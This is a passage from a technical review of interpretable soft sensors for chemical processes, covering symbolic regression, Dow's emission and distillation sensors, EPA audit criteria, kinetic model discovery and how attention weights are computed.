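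The equation search can also rank the inputs. *Variable Selection in Industrial Datasets using Pareto Genetic Programming* (Smits, Kordon and colleagues, 2005) scores each variable by the fitness of the formulas that contain it. In a simple version, a formula with a fitness of 0.8 that uses T and R would give 0.4 to each, and the program would add up these credits over the population. Unlike a correlation coefficient, this score can detect an input that matters only in combination with another. But duplicate instruments can distort the ranking. If half the good formulas use T1 and the other half T2, each thermometer gets half the credit, and both may rank below an input that matters less.

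*Process and Performance Modeling in Production Scale Up Challenge* (2016), by a Dow team, applied several kinds of regression, including symbolic regression, to two performance measures from a scale-up project. All the methods agreed on several important factors. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods fitted to the same dataset can pick up the same chance correlations. Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, predicted best, but its model contained all the factors and their interactions.

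Reducing the number of inputs is not always necessary. Lima, Nordhus and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Symbolic Regression-Based ATR-FTIR Calibration Models*, used symbolic regression to monitor crystallisation from infrared spectra, in which neighbouring wavelengths carry much the same information. PLS was designed for such inputs, but it had larger test errors than symbolic regression and depended more on how the team prepared the spectra.

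### Time delays and surplus rows

Suppose the column's product at noon depends on the tray temperature at 11:40. A search that has only the noon temperature will find a weaker relationship than the real one. The simplest remedy is to add lagged inputs, so that the temperatures at five-minute intervals from 11:00 to noon become 13 separate inputs. With 30 instruments, that makes 390 inputs, and the number of possible nine-node formulas rises from about 100 billion to 33 quadrillion. Adjacent lags are also nearly identical, which repeats the problem of the two thermometers many times. *Symbolic Regression for Industrial Applications* (Calapristi, Patane and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks to address this problem in soft sensors.

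Dow estimated the delays before the search. For each input, its method fits a hump-shaped weighting curve over the past readings, with the peak at the delay, and uses the weighted average as a single input, so 30 instruments still give 30 columns. The hump also allows for mixing in vessels, which spreads the effect of a change over time. However, a fixed curve assumes a fixed delay, and the actual delay shortens when the flow rises because material passes through pipes and tanks faster.

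Dow used support vector regression to reduce the number of rows. This method draws a tube of a chosen width around a fitted curve. Points inside the tube have no influence on the curve, so the developers can delete them and keep only the points on the tube's edge or outside it. But a point may lie outside because the laboratory made a mistake, so Dow's procedure also checks for outliers.

Kordon and colleagues follow one emissions sensor through all these steps. The sensor appears to use the same data as the VOC formula in Dow's patent, since both had eight candidate inputs and 251 training points. Four inputs seemed to be enough in the neural network analysis, and the developers settled on the four after talking to process engineers. Selecting support vectors cut the 251 points to 34. Dow then ran the search 20 times, with 500 formulas and 100 generations in each run, and picked a formula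 with an R² of 0.87.

The equation and a support vector model both extrapolated well to the test points, while the neural network extrapolated badly. The equation's other advantages were that engineers could read it and enter it directly into the control system. The severity of the test is unclear because the tutorial puts the test points about 140% outside the training range, while the patent gives 20%.

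### Several equations at once

Independent runs of a search often return formulas with similar accuracy but different structures. This makes it hard to identify a single correct equation, but the formulas can be combined into an ensemble, which calculates every formula and reports the average or the median. Dow's final emissions sensor combined eight formulas. According to Jordaan, Kordon and Chiang (2006), an ensemble gives a steadier estimate, the spread between its formulas provides a measure of confidence, and a sudden increase in that spread can reveal a fault.

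The three column equations from earlier form a small ensemble. They normally agree, but with T2 reading 2 degrees high they gave 2.0%, 2.3% and 0.0%. The median is still 2.0%, and the 2.3-point spread shows the operator that something is wrong. This works only if the equations use the instruments differently. Eight formulas containing 0.15T1 + 0.15T2 would all give 2.3%, and the operator would have no warning.

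Averaging makes the model harder to read, since eight formulas of 13 nodes each total 104 nodes. To find out why the estimate rose, an engineer has to work through all eight formulas or calculate how much each input changed the average, which is already close to a post-hoc explanation.

### Estimating viscosity from a batch record

The product in the mixing study is a thick, non-Newtonian liquid, meaning its viscosity depends on how hard it is stirred. No accurate physical model of its viscosity exists, and the manufacturer has to discard any batch that ends outside the limits. Kay and colleagues trained their sensor on 30 batches. They tested it on 16 from the same production line, recorded at a different time of year, and on 11 from a similar process that makes a variant of the product.

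PLS first identified the instruments and periods most related to viscosity, leaving 8 instruments and 300 time steps, or 2,400 numbers per batch. Inputs were chosen for their importance across the datasets, so the test batches may have influenced the choice. If so, the later tests are less independent than they appear.

Kay and colleagues then compressed these data with autoencoders, neural networks trained to reconstruct their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. If the reconstruction is good, the few numbers in that layer, called latent variables, must contain most of the information in the input. One autoencoder had 16 latent variables and another had four. Because the autoencoders were trained without the viscosity, they may keep large variations that are irrelevant to it and lose small ones that help predict it.

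Finally, a second network turned the latent variables into an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. For a measured viscosity y, training minimises a quantity equivalent to

ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

A larger σ reduces the penalty for a large error but raises the first term, so training pushes σ towards the actual size of the network's errors. Kay and colleagues compared this noise-estimating network with a Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between batches, and with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight. The errors below are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the measured value.

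| Model | Latent variables | Error, same line | Error, product variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-estimating network | 16 | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Noise-estimating network | 4 | 8.3% | 10.1% |
| Gaussian process | 16 | about 29,000% | about 1,600% |
| Gaussian process | 4 | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Bayesian network | 16 | 10.3% | 17.6% |
| Bayesian network | 4 | 12.3% | 10.0% |

An error of 8% to 10% is about the lowest this test can show. Kay and colleagues estimate that the viscosity measurements themselves have a standard deviation of 8% to 13.3%. If those measurement errors are normally distributed, even a perfect sensor would appear to be wrong by about 6% to 11% on average.

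A sensor that always predicted the same value could score equally well if the true viscosity hardly varied. This seems to have happened with the product variant. With four latent variables, all three models predicted nearly the same viscosity for every batch, and their errors were almost identical. The latent variables also barely changed between batches. Kay and colleagues suggest that the viscosity may have been constant, or that the compression had lost the relevant information. In either case, a plant would have little reason to install the sensor, because operators could use the average viscosity instead.

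The uncertainty estimates need the same care. The measured viscosities all fell within three standard deviations of the four-variable network's estimates, but that range was wide, about ±35% on the same production line. The Bayesian network's ranges were too narrow and, with four latent variables, contained only 6% of the measurements from that line.

The group then replaced the neural network with equations, in *Symbolic regression based interpretable data-driven soft-sensor for process quality control* (2023). The new pipeline has five stages:

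- Screening removes unusable parts of the historical data.
- PLS identifies the critical instruments and periods, much as before.
- Statistics summarise each critical instrument's readings, which takes the place of the autoencoder.
- Several versions of symbolic regression search for a formula that relates these statistics to the quality of the batch.
- Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied values, estimates the uncertainty.

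The group tested the equations on batches from different seasons and formulations and compared them with the noise-estimating network. It reports that the equations were accurate, robust and responsive to changes in the process data. Responsiveness is the most interesting result because the earlier estimates varied so little. But a formula can respond to noise as readily as to viscosity, so the estimates would also have to rise and fall with the laboratory values from batch to batch to show that the equations track viscosity.

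The group also takes the results as a sign that the equations captured part of the true relationship between process and product. With laboratory errors of around 10%, many different formulas would fit about equally well, so this is hard to establish from accuracy alone. A stronger argument for using an equation is that a plant can enter it into its existing control system more easily than a neural network.

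### Can an engineer still read the equation?

A short equation is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know what its inputs mean. PLS latent variables are the easier kind to trace because they are weighted sums. If t = 0.5T1 + 0.5T2, where T1 and T2 are thermometer readings, then y = 2.0 + 0.3t − 0.1R expands to y = 2.0 + 0.15T1 + 0.15T2 − 0.1R. But in the viscosity case, one latent variable could be a sum of 2,400 terms. An engineer could plot the weights against time to see which part of the batch matters, but could hardly check them one by one.

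The autoencoder's latent variables are much harder to interpret. In the four-variable version, the data pass through layers of 977, 231 and 48 nodes before reaching the latent variables. An equation such as y = 3 + 2z₁, where z₁ is one of those four variables, would have only five nodes in its expression tree, but it would still be a black box because z₁ is computed by those layers.

Unfamiliar conditions are also harder to notice when the meaning of the variables is hidden. The Gaussian process with 16 latent variables failed because the values of those variables in the test batches were far from those in the training batches. An engineer can see that a tank is 15 degrees hotter than ever before, but cannot tell whether z₁ = 4 is unusual without comparing it with the training values.

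Batch statistics are easier to understand. Suppose a search returned this formula (the numbers are illustrative):

viscosity = 40 − 0.5 × (mean temperature in final mixing) + 2 × (standard deviation of pump pressure)

An engineer can judge whether hotter mixing should make the product thinner. The pressure term is harder to judge, because unsteady pressure might affect the product, result from a thick product, or come from a worn pump. Averages also discard the order of events. A batch held at 60 °C has the same mean temperature as one that spends half its time at 50 °C and half at 70 °C. The standard deviation separates the two, but it is the same whether the second batch was heated from 50 °C to 70 °C or cooled from 70 °C to 50 °C.

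Summary statistics can also multiply the number of inputs. *Machine learning-based prediction of polyvinyl alcohol product viscosity* (2026) describes a plant where several batches make up one lot. One of the paper's models has 13 basic variables, to which the developers added squares and products, making 104 features if they used every pair. They then took the mean, maximum, minimum and median of each feature over the lot, for a total of 416, and had to select variables again.

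Inputs based on process knowledge are usually the most readable. For a fermentation that makes sodium gluconate, *Metabolic state-driven monitoring and control of abnormal pigment formation* (2026) converts concentrations into rates that biologists already use, such as glucose consumed per unit of cell mass. These rates are easy to interpret, but those for glucose consumption and product formation had a correlation of 0.92. A formula could use either one, and which it used would be little evidence of which causes the pigment.

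A compromise is to learn latent variables from small groups of related inputs. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Property Modeling in Complex Multi‐Variable Systems* (2026) does this for chromatography, a laboratory method of separating chemicals. A neural network condenses the solvent mixture into one index and the dissolved substance into another, and symbolic regression finds a formula that connects the indices to the result. Each index has a restricted set of inputs, so a chemist knows which part of the system it describes. Expert chemists evaluated the indices and the equations. A plant could group its instruments by vessel or by stage in the same way, although the chromatography model is not itself a soft sensor.

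### Units, signs and building blocks

Process knowledge can also restrict the formulas themselves. Dow's emissions formula added a vacuum reading to a water temperature, which a check of units would have caught. PySR can add a large penalty to the error of any formula whose units don't match. However, a fitted constant may have its own units, so the term 0.3T in the column equation is legitimate if 0.3 is in percentage points per degree. Likewise, vacuum + 2.1 × temperature would pass if 2.1 is in units of pressure per degree. A formula can therefore have consistent units and still be physically wrong.

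A stricter approach is to make every input dimensionless before the search. The Reynolds number, for example, is density × velocity × pipe diameter ÷ viscosity. The units cancel, so four inputs become one that chemical engineers already know. Jarmatz (2024) used dimensionless numbers in a soft sensor for fouling, the build-up of deposits, in two pipe fittings, one of which instruments could not reach. The study compared linear regression, symbolic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on these inputs. *Dimensionally Consistent Formation Pressure Prediction from Borehole Sensing Data* (2026) applies the idea to the target by searching for a formula for a ratio of pressures.

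Signs are a matter of slopes. To require that extra reflux never raises the impurity, the program has to check that the derivative of y with respect to R is never positive in the operating range. Take this candidate for the column:

y = 2.0 + 0.3T − 0.1R + 0.02TR

Its derivative with respect to R is −0.1 + 0.02T. For T between −8 and 8, the derivative runs from −0.26 to 0.06, and it is positive whenever the tray is more than 5 degrees hotter than normal. The program would reject or penalise this formula, even if it fits the historical data better than the plain one.

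Two common ways to find the range of a slope are sampling and interval arithmetic. Sampling calculates the slope at many points and can miss a small region where the sign is wrong. Interval arithmetic uses the lower and upper limits of each term, so it misses no such region, but it can reject good formulas. For example, a slope of T² − T is never positive for T between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately, adds a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0, and gives an upper limit of 1.

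Requiring an input's effect to have a particular sign is most useful where controllers have distorted the records, because a formula fitted to the data alone may have the wrong sign. But if the engineer is wrong about the sign, the search will return a formula with the same error, and checking the signs later against the same belief will not reveal it.

Another option is to choose the building blocks. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) recommends supplying the search with expressions from physical laws and chemical engineering, because this limits the candidates in advance and can improve extrapolation. For a reactor, an engineer might supply exp(−a/T) as a block and leave out sines.

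Engineers can also change how the search scores formulas. To develop a soft sensor for fouling in a plate-fin heat exchanger, Safikou and Bollas (2024) combined symbolic regression with information theory to find formulas that respond strongly to fouling and hardly at all to other uncertainties. They then used symbolic regression again to find how the fouling grows over time and estimate the exchanger's remaining useful life.

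### Kinetic and formulation models

Much of the recent work on knowledge-guided search builds kinetic models instead of soft sensors. A soft sensor calculates a quantity's current value from current and recent readings. A kinetic model gives the rates at which concentrations change, and a computer adds up those rates over time to simulate a whole batch. Such a model can become part of a soft sensor, but only if something corrects it when the simulation deviates from the real batch.

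Conservation laws fit naturally into rate equations. Palma Banos, Kress and colleagues (2025), in *Stoichiometrically-informed symbolic regression for extracting chemical reaction mechanisms from data*, search over lists of reactions instead of arbitrary formulas. If the program proposes A + B → C with a rate constant k, the equations follow automatically:

- d[A]/dt = −k[A][B]
- d[B]/dt = −k[A][B]
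- d[C]/dt = +k[A][B]

The square brackets stand for concentrations. Every candidate that produces C by this reaction must use up A and B in the right proportions. An unrestricted search could give each substance an unrelated formula, and some of those formulas would lead to negative concentrations. Palma Banos and colleagues report excellent agreement with the true mechanisms, even with sparse and noisy data. However, proportions alone do not guarantee that mass is conserved. Their examples of possible reactions include 2A + 3B + C → A + 2B, in which one unit of each substance disappears and nothing replaces it. A program could rule out that reaction using only the coefficients, but it would need the molecular masses to check a reaction such as A + B → C.

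Riezzo, Rogers and colleagues (2026) show in *A Data-Efficient Symbolic Regression Framework for Automated Interpretable Bioprocess Modelling* that a model can easily fit the data well with the wrong kinetics. They simulated three fermentations in which yeast grows on two sugars and makes astaxanthin, a red pigment. In the true model, each sugar slows growth on the other. They gave PySR a textbook model without this effect and had it search for two growth terms to correct the model.

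In their first approach, PySR put candidate terms into the model, simulated the fermentations and compared the resulting concentrations with the data. The average error was a respectable 8.9%, but the terms were wrong. Concentrations are accumulated rates, so different rates can produce the same concentration. For example, if one candidate has the yeast growing by 1 gram per litre in the first hour and 3 in the second, and another has it growing by 2 in each, both give the same total after two hours.

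In their other approach, the team first estimated how the two growth terms changed over time, then searched for formulas that matched those curves directly. The average error in the concentrations fell to 3.5%, and PySR recovered both true formulas. It found the simpler one without help, but for the other, the team had to freeze parts of the best candidate and let the search alter the rest.

To choose among candidates, Riezzo and colleagues used the corrected Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra constants more heavily when data are scarce:

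AICc = n ln(S/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted constants. The formula with the lowest value is chosen. With 30 data points, the last term is about 0.9 for a formula with three constants and 11.6 for one with ten. This criterion would suit the viscosity problem, which has 30 batches. The fermentation data contained no noise, and estimating rates from noisy concentrations is much harder, so the recovery of the true formulas is best seen as a result for ideal conditions. In a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, Forster also avoided simulating every candidate and obtained closed-form bioprocess models that performed about as well as neural networks in numerical examples.

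Experiments can separate formulas that fit the existing data equally well. Rogers, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Knowledge-Guided Symbolic Regression and Model-Based Design of Experiments*, tried this on a simulated process for making creams, again with co-authors from Unilever. They required every rate to have the form

rate = k × (f − b/K)

where f and b drive the process forwards and backwards, k is a rate constant and K an equilibrium constant. Each of the four could be a formula in its own right. PySR assigned an infinite error to any candidate with a different structure. After each search, the program designed a new experiment in which the leading candidates disagreed as much as possible about the final product.

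In a test that started with four simulated experiments, this reduced the prediction error from 3.87% to 0.14% by the third round when PySR began each search afresh, and from 3.90% to 0.30% by the fourth when it carried formulas over from the previous round. Both versions then got worse. The error of the version that started afresh stayed at around 4%, even with five more experiments and ten times as long to search. In the other version, PySR had already found the true formula for one rate, but the selection rule replaced it with a simpler approximation. The rule scores a formula by how much the logarithm of the error falls for each added node. The approximation had a mean squared error of 0.0086 and scored 1.3, while a far more accurate candidate, with an error of 0.00001, scored 1.1. One more experiment raised the approximation's error to 0.011, and the true formula ranked first again.

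Plants can rarely run such experiments because they have to keep making saleable product, so soft sensor developers must rely more on the constraints and on existing records.

In *Domain Knowledge Constrained Symbolic Regression for Optimising Dermal Drug Formulations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used data from real experiments to model how ibuprofen is released from skin preparations. They restricted the operators and required every candidate equation to give physically possible predictions across the range of recipes considered. An optimiser then used the chosen model to propose new recipes, and an experiment confirmed that one of them beat the best previous result. The model was better at ranking recipes than at predicting exact values. That is good enough for choosing a recipe, but a soft sensor in a control loop needs accurate values.

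## Have equation-based sensors worked in operating plants?

Dow Chemical, which began developing equation-based soft sensors in 1997, has probably published the longest record of their use in working plants. Arthur Kordon and three Dow colleagues reviewed the results in *Consider Robust Inferential Sensors* (Chemical Processing, 2014), when some of the sensors had been running for about ten years. They reported that the sensors worked well as long as someone kept refitting them. Nearly all the evidence comes from the people who built the sensors.

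Kordon, Castillo and colleagues list five of the earlier sensors in *Application Issues of Genetic Programming in Industry*. The interface level in the first two rows is the height of the boundary between two liquids in a vessel.

| Target variable | Candidate inputs | Data points | Final equations | Inputs per equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface level (published 2001) | 25 | 6,500 | 3 | 2 |
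| Interface level (published 2003) | 28 | 2,850 | 1 | 3 |
| Emissions | 8 | 251 | 2 | 4 |
| Biomass | 10 | 705 | 9 | 2–3 |
| Propylene | 23 | 6,900 | 4 | 2–3 |

The counts are not entirely reliable, because one of the propylene equations contains five measurements and Dow's tutorial gives eight equations for the emissions sensor instead of two. Still, the formulas are small enough that an engineer could check any one of them in an afternoon.

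### Propylene and biomass

The propylene sensor serves a distillation column whose analyser reports every ten minutes, which is too slow for control. Dow's equations give an estimate every minute. The developers ran five independent searches and showed the process engineers 12 formulas from the Pareto front. All 12 had an R² of 0.97 or 0.98, too close to choose among them on accuracy. The team judged them by how they behaved in what-if tests outside the data, whether they made physical sense, and whether they used different inputs. The sensor went into service in May 2004.

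Kordon and colleagues print two of the equations. Each is a constant plus a second constant times a fraction. The first fraction contains a tray temperature, the vapour and the reflux flow. The second contains the feed, the vapour, the reflux flow and the difference between two tray temperatures. A rise in pressure heats both trays by a similar amount, so the difference should change much less than either temperature. An engineer who knows that pressure changes can make tray temperatures misleading can see from the formula that the second equation is partly protected from this error.

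The 2014 article describes three equations instead of four and doesn't explain the change. It uses the standard deviation of the three estimates as a warning signal, with a limit above which the estimates differ too much. In the earlier column example, a faulty thermometer made three equations give 2.0%, 2.3% and 0.0%. Their standard deviation is about 1.25 percentage points, compared with zero in normal operation. Dow's ensembles normally report the average, which here is 1.4%, so the ensemble would detect the fault but not correct it.

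Using different inputs also gives the sensor only limited protection. Both of the printed equations contain the reflux flow, so a faulty reflux meter would distort both. If it pushed all the estimates in the same direction, their standard deviation could stay low while their average was wrong. Comparison with the analyser, which still supplies 144 values a day, would eventually reveal this. Neither account gives the sensor's error since it went into service, although Dow must have had plenty of data to calculate it.

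Dow's fermentation sensor estimates biomass, the quantity of microbial cells in the tank, by combining nine equations that each use two or three of ten possible inputs. The equations have 18 to 27 inputs in total, so if they used the ten instruments evenly, one instrument failure would affect only two or three equations. But an equation search tends to select the most informative inputs more often, so the failure of a frequently used instrument could affect most of the ensemble. The chapter doesn't report this sensor's error in service either.

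### Ten years of emission audits

The strongest evidence comes from two gas turbines, where Dow had to compare the sensor estimates regularly with independent measurements. The turbines burn various fuels, including hydrogen and offgas, and emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are air pollutants. Stefanov, Chiang and colleagues report in *Successful Industrial Application of Robust Inferential Sensors for NOx Emissions Monitoring* that Dow needed to replace a vendor-installed monitoring system in 2004 and that an in-house sensor was much cheaper.

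The inputs included the steam injection flow, the power output and the offgas flow. Steam cools the flame, which reduces the formation of NOx. A sensor of this kind might look like this (the formula and numbers are illustrative):

NOx = 10 + 3P/S

Here NOx is in parts per million (ppm), P is the power in megawatts and S is the steam flow in tonnes per hour. At 80 megawatts and 8 tonnes per hour, the estimate is 10 + 30 = 40 ppm.

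Dow compared PLS with genetic programming before installing anything. Stefanov and colleagues report that the equations from genetic programming were superior, but give no error figures. The result is plausible, because a linear model of P and S can't represent a ratio. But PLS could have fitted the formula above exactly if an engineer had thought to supply P/S as an input. The benefit of the search would then be that it found the ratio. The comparison didn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show whether a black box would have been more accurate.

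The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks emission monitors with a relative accuracy test audit. Testers measure the gas in the stack with an approved reference method while the sensor makes its estimates. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) defines relative accuracy, which in symbols is:

relative accuracy = (|d| + c)/m × 100%

Here d is the average difference between the sensor and the reference method, and m is the average reference measurement. The term c allows for scatter and equals t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of test runs and t is a factor from a statistical table, about 2.31 for nine runs. A lower percentage is better, despite the name.

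Suppose nine runs average 40 ppm, and the sensor reads 1.5 ppm too high on average with a standard deviation of 1.3 ppm. Then c is 1.0 ppm and the relative accuracy is (1.5 + 1.0)/40, or about 6.3%. If the sensor read 2.5 ppm too high on average with the same scatter, the result would be about 8.8%.

Both results would normally pass, since the general limit in EPA's *Alternate performance specifications for relative accuracy* (2022) is 10%. But the 2014 article puts the threshold for annual testing at 7.5%, so the first sensor's next audit would be due in a year and the second's in six months. At 40 ppm, a 7.5% limit is fairly demanding, because it leaves 3 ppm for bias and scatter together.

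Over ten years, the turbine sensors qualified for annual testing in every audit but one. In that audit they apparently passed with a result above 7.5%, and they had to be audited again after six months. After both turbines had a mechanical rebuild in 2008, the sensors qualified for annual testing again. The article says Dow did not need a different model structure, but the constants in the equations may have changed.

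Dow first found a separate equation for each turbine. The developers then saw that the two equations behaved similarly over the normal operating conditions, so they fitted the simpler one to both turbines. Kordon and his co-authors regard this as a sign that equations are superior, although one could also compare two neural networks by plotting their outputs, and then train one design on both turbines. The equations made it easier to see which was simpler and which inputs the change would affect.

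The audits are good evidence, but there were few of them. One audit per turbine per year would make about 20 in total, each covering a short period. In the EPA specification, a basic test has nine runs with at least 21 minutes of sampling each, so the minimum is a little over three hours. The runs must cover low, medium and high loads, so a sensor can't pass by being right at only one load. The specification applies to systems installed after April 2009, so Dow's earlier audits may have differed in detail.

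The sensor's success was also partly due to a system that checked its inputs. Stefanov and colleagues say this system provided a backup for each input, so the sensor could keep running when an instrument failed. A plant could use the same checks with a black-box model.

Black-box sensors had already passed certification for emissions monitoring a decade earlier. *Implementation of a Software CEM for NOx Emissions Monitoring* (Havener and Terhune, 1993) describes a sensor for a gas-fired boiler at Eastman Chemical's plant in Batesville, Arkansas, which used neural networks among other techniques. Developing it and obtaining the permit took 60 days. Havener worked for the vendor, Pavilion Technologies, but Kordon and his co-authors also accept that neural networks are accurate enough for emission rules. The turbine audits therefore show that a short equation is sufficient for emissions monitoring,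 but not that it is necessary.

### Running and maintaining an equation

Dow's case for equations was largely practical. Engineers can enter a short formula directly into almost any control system, whereas the neural-network sensors of the time needed special software and run-time licences. The argument is weaker against small networks. A network with four inputs and ten hidden nodes has 61 constants, so an engineer could type it in as a long formula, though checking it would be harder.

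An engineer can also derive an equation's sensitivities, meaning how much the estimate changes when an input changes. For the illustrative turbine formula, the sensitivity to steam is −3P/S². At 80 megawatts and 8 tonnes of steam per hour, NOx falls at a rate of 3.75 ppm per extra tonne per hour. At 12 tonnes, the rate is only 1.67 ppm. This matters for control because a controller that used 3.75 at every steam flow would add too little steam at high flows.

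Software can calculate the same kind of slope for a neural network, but only at one operating point at a time. The formula shows that steam's effect has the right sign at every positive power. It also shows that the estimate rises without limit as the steam flow approaches zero, so Dow's engineers would have to decide what the sensor should do when the steam is off.

Maintenance usually means refitting the constants once a quarter, or sooner if the estimates get worse. To refit the turbine formula, the engineer calculates P/S for each recent measurement and fits a straight line to find new values for the 10 and the 3. The printed propylene equations have the same structure, with two constants each. According to the 2014 article, refitting requires no special training.

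The same article calls support for these sensors one of the biggest obstacles to using them widely, because it requires knowledge of statistics and machine learning. Refitting is easy, but it takes more skill to judge whether a bad estimate calls for new constants, a new equation or a repaired instrument. If the steam meter drifts to read 10% high, for example, refitting changes the constant from 3 to 3.3 and the estimates look right again. When someone later repairs the meter, the formula gives 43 ppm instead of 40. An engineer who sees the constant jump at least has a reason to check the meter.

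If Dow refitted the turbine equations every quarter, the ten-year record covers as many as 40 sets of constants. The record is then evidence that the form of the equations lasted with regular maintenance, but not that an equation with fixed constants stayed accurate for ten years.

### Extrapolation and missing failures

According to the 2014 article, well-chosen equations can be reliable 20–25% outside the range of their training data. The article cites "several implemented cases" as evidence and refers to a book by Kordon for the details. The percentage could be relative to the width of the range or to its highest value. If a tray ran between 60 and 80 °C in the training data, 25% outside the range could mean 85 °C on the first reading or 100 °C on the second.

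The article is more cautious elsewhere. It calls extrapolation unreliable with any technique, and estimates that at least 30% of sensors in use have to handle conditions 20% outside their development range. It says those sensors must be redesigned with an entirely new structure, which is hard to reconcile with reliable performance at 20–25% outside the range. Perhaps some equations stay reliable that far out and others don't, but then operators need to know in advance which kind they have.

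A sensor could pass every turbine audit and still extrapolate badly. The EPA specification requires the operator to define a permitted range for each input, and estimates made from inputs outside that range don't count as valid data.

The emissions sensor with 251 training points, in service since August 2001, did well in a more direct test, on points outside its training range. Kordon and colleagues put those points about 40% outside the range in the 2007 version of their tutorial, so the 140% in the earlier version may be a misprint, though the patent gives 20%. A support vector model, which is not a readable equation, also did well in this test, which suggests that good extrapolation depends on a model's smoothness rather than its readability.

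The larger problem is that Dow chose which cases to publish. Kordon, a co-inventor of the method that Dow Global Technologies patented, wrote most of the accounts with his colleagues. The table of applications in the 2006 chapter is explicitly a selection. The accounts omit how many sensors Dow started, how many of them it abandoned and how many of them operators switched off, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

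The same problem affects Dow's criticism of its competitors. The tutorial says that neural-network sensors have a low survival rate after three years, but gives no figure for them or for equation-based sensors. A fair comparison would follow every sensor of both kinds from installation, because a company is more likely to write about an equation that lasted ten years than about one that failed after two.

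Dow's developers acknowledged some disadvantages. In the 2006 chapter, Kordon and colleagues say that genetic programming typically gives less accurate models than neural networks, and that the search takes a lot of computing. They also complain about the lack of professional software and the difficulty of persuading managers to try an unfamiliar method. The 2014 article adds that a new control system, a redesigned unit or a new type of product requires a new model. So the 2008 turbine rebuild presumably left the relationship between the inputs and NOx largely intact.

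Other accounts give only limited support for equation-based sensors in operating plants. Kochueva and Nikolskii (2021), in *Data Analysis and Symbolic Regression Models for Predicting CO and NOx Emissions*, extended the work beyond Dow by applying symbolic regression to public gas turbine data, but historical data can't show whether operators would keep such a sensor running.

DuPont, another large chemical company, prefers different methods. *Data Science Applications for Process Improvement at Dupont* reports that the company's data scientists always evaluate elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Elastic net gives them coefficients they can read, and XGBoost can fit nonlinear effects. A plant that wants a readable model may therefore get one from a linear method, without searching for an equation.

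## How does an attention model produce its own explanation?

An attention model is a neural network that calculates a weight for each of its inputs every time it makes an estimate. It uses these weights to calculate the estimate and can also output them. An engineer who gets an estimate of 2.5% impurity can see, for example, that the tray temperature had a weight of 0.67 and the reflux 0.24. Unlike symbolic regression, which replaces the neural network with an equation, attention keeps the network and its thousands of constants and makes one step of the calculation visible.

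### From scores to a prediction

Suppose a network for the distillation column has three inputs: the tray temperature, the reflux and the pressure. One part of the network gives each input a score, which can be any number. Let the scores be 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns each score sᵢ into a weight wᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, for a total of 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1.

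Another part of the network converts each reading into a value. Let the values be 0.9 for the tray temperature, −0.4 for the reflux and 0 for the pressure, which is normal today. The network multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results:

0.67 × 0.9 + 0.24 × (−0.4) + 0.09 × 0 ≈ 0.5

The last part of the network turns this sum into a prediction. In this example, it only adds the normal impurity of 2.0%, which gives 2.5%.

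The weights alone don't show how each input affected the estimate. The reflux lowered it, but its weight is positive like the others, so an engineer who sees only the weights can't check the sign of any input's effect. The pressure contributed nothing, even though its weight is 0.09. In a real network, each value is usually a list of numbers, often 64 or more, and several more layers follow the weighted sum.

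Training adjusts the constants that produce the scores, usually only to reduce the prediction error, without any target values for the weights. The trained network calculates new scores for every sample, so the weights can change from one minute to the next, whereas the 0.3 in the column equation stays the same until someone refits the equation.

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Some designs divide the scores by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 doubles scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, and the weights become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. How decisive an explanation looks therefore depends partly on a setting the developer chose. The weights are also relative, so they would add up to 1 even if all three inputs were useless.

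*Machine Learning for Designing Perovskites and Perovskite‐Inspired Solar Materials*, a review from another field, classes attention as intrinsic interpretability because the model computes the weights while making the prediction, not in a separate analysis afterwards. If intrinsic means that a person can read the model's own form, attention only partly qualifies, because the weights are readable but the scores behind them come from a network that nobody can follow. The weights also may not reflect how the model reached its prediction, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* advises against treating them as causal explanations without independent validation.

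### Variables, delays and pairs of sensors

The three weights above are attention over variables, with one weight per instrument. Attention over time delays works the same way, but each score is for a moment in time. In the earlier example, where the product at noon depends on the tray temperature at 11:40, the network should learn to give most of the weight to the ninth of the 13 readings. Unlike the fixed curve in Dow's method, attention weights can in principle adjust when the delay changes with the flow.

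Attention between sensors produces a square table with one row per sensor. Each row contains the weights the network uses to mix the other sensors' readings into that sensor's own. The table has nine weights for three sensors and 529 for 23.

The usual way to fill such a table is self-attention. Three learned matrices convert each sensor's readings into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To get the score of sensor j in the row of sensor i, the network multiplies i's query by j's key, number by number, adds up the products and divides by √d, where d is the length of the lists. Suppose the tray temperature's query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three keys are:

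- tray temperature (1, 1, 1, 1), with a sum of 4
- reflux (1, 1, 0, 0), with a sum of 2
- pressure (1, −1, 1, −1), with a sum of 0

Since d is 4, the network divides by 2 and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives the same weights as before. For all sensors at once, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values. Without the division, long lists would produce large scores, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to one sensor. The same formula works for moments in time if each row belongs to a time step. Most networks also run several copies of the calculation side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. A network with two layers of six heads produces 12 tables for every estimate, and someone has to decide which of them to show an engineer, or how to average them.

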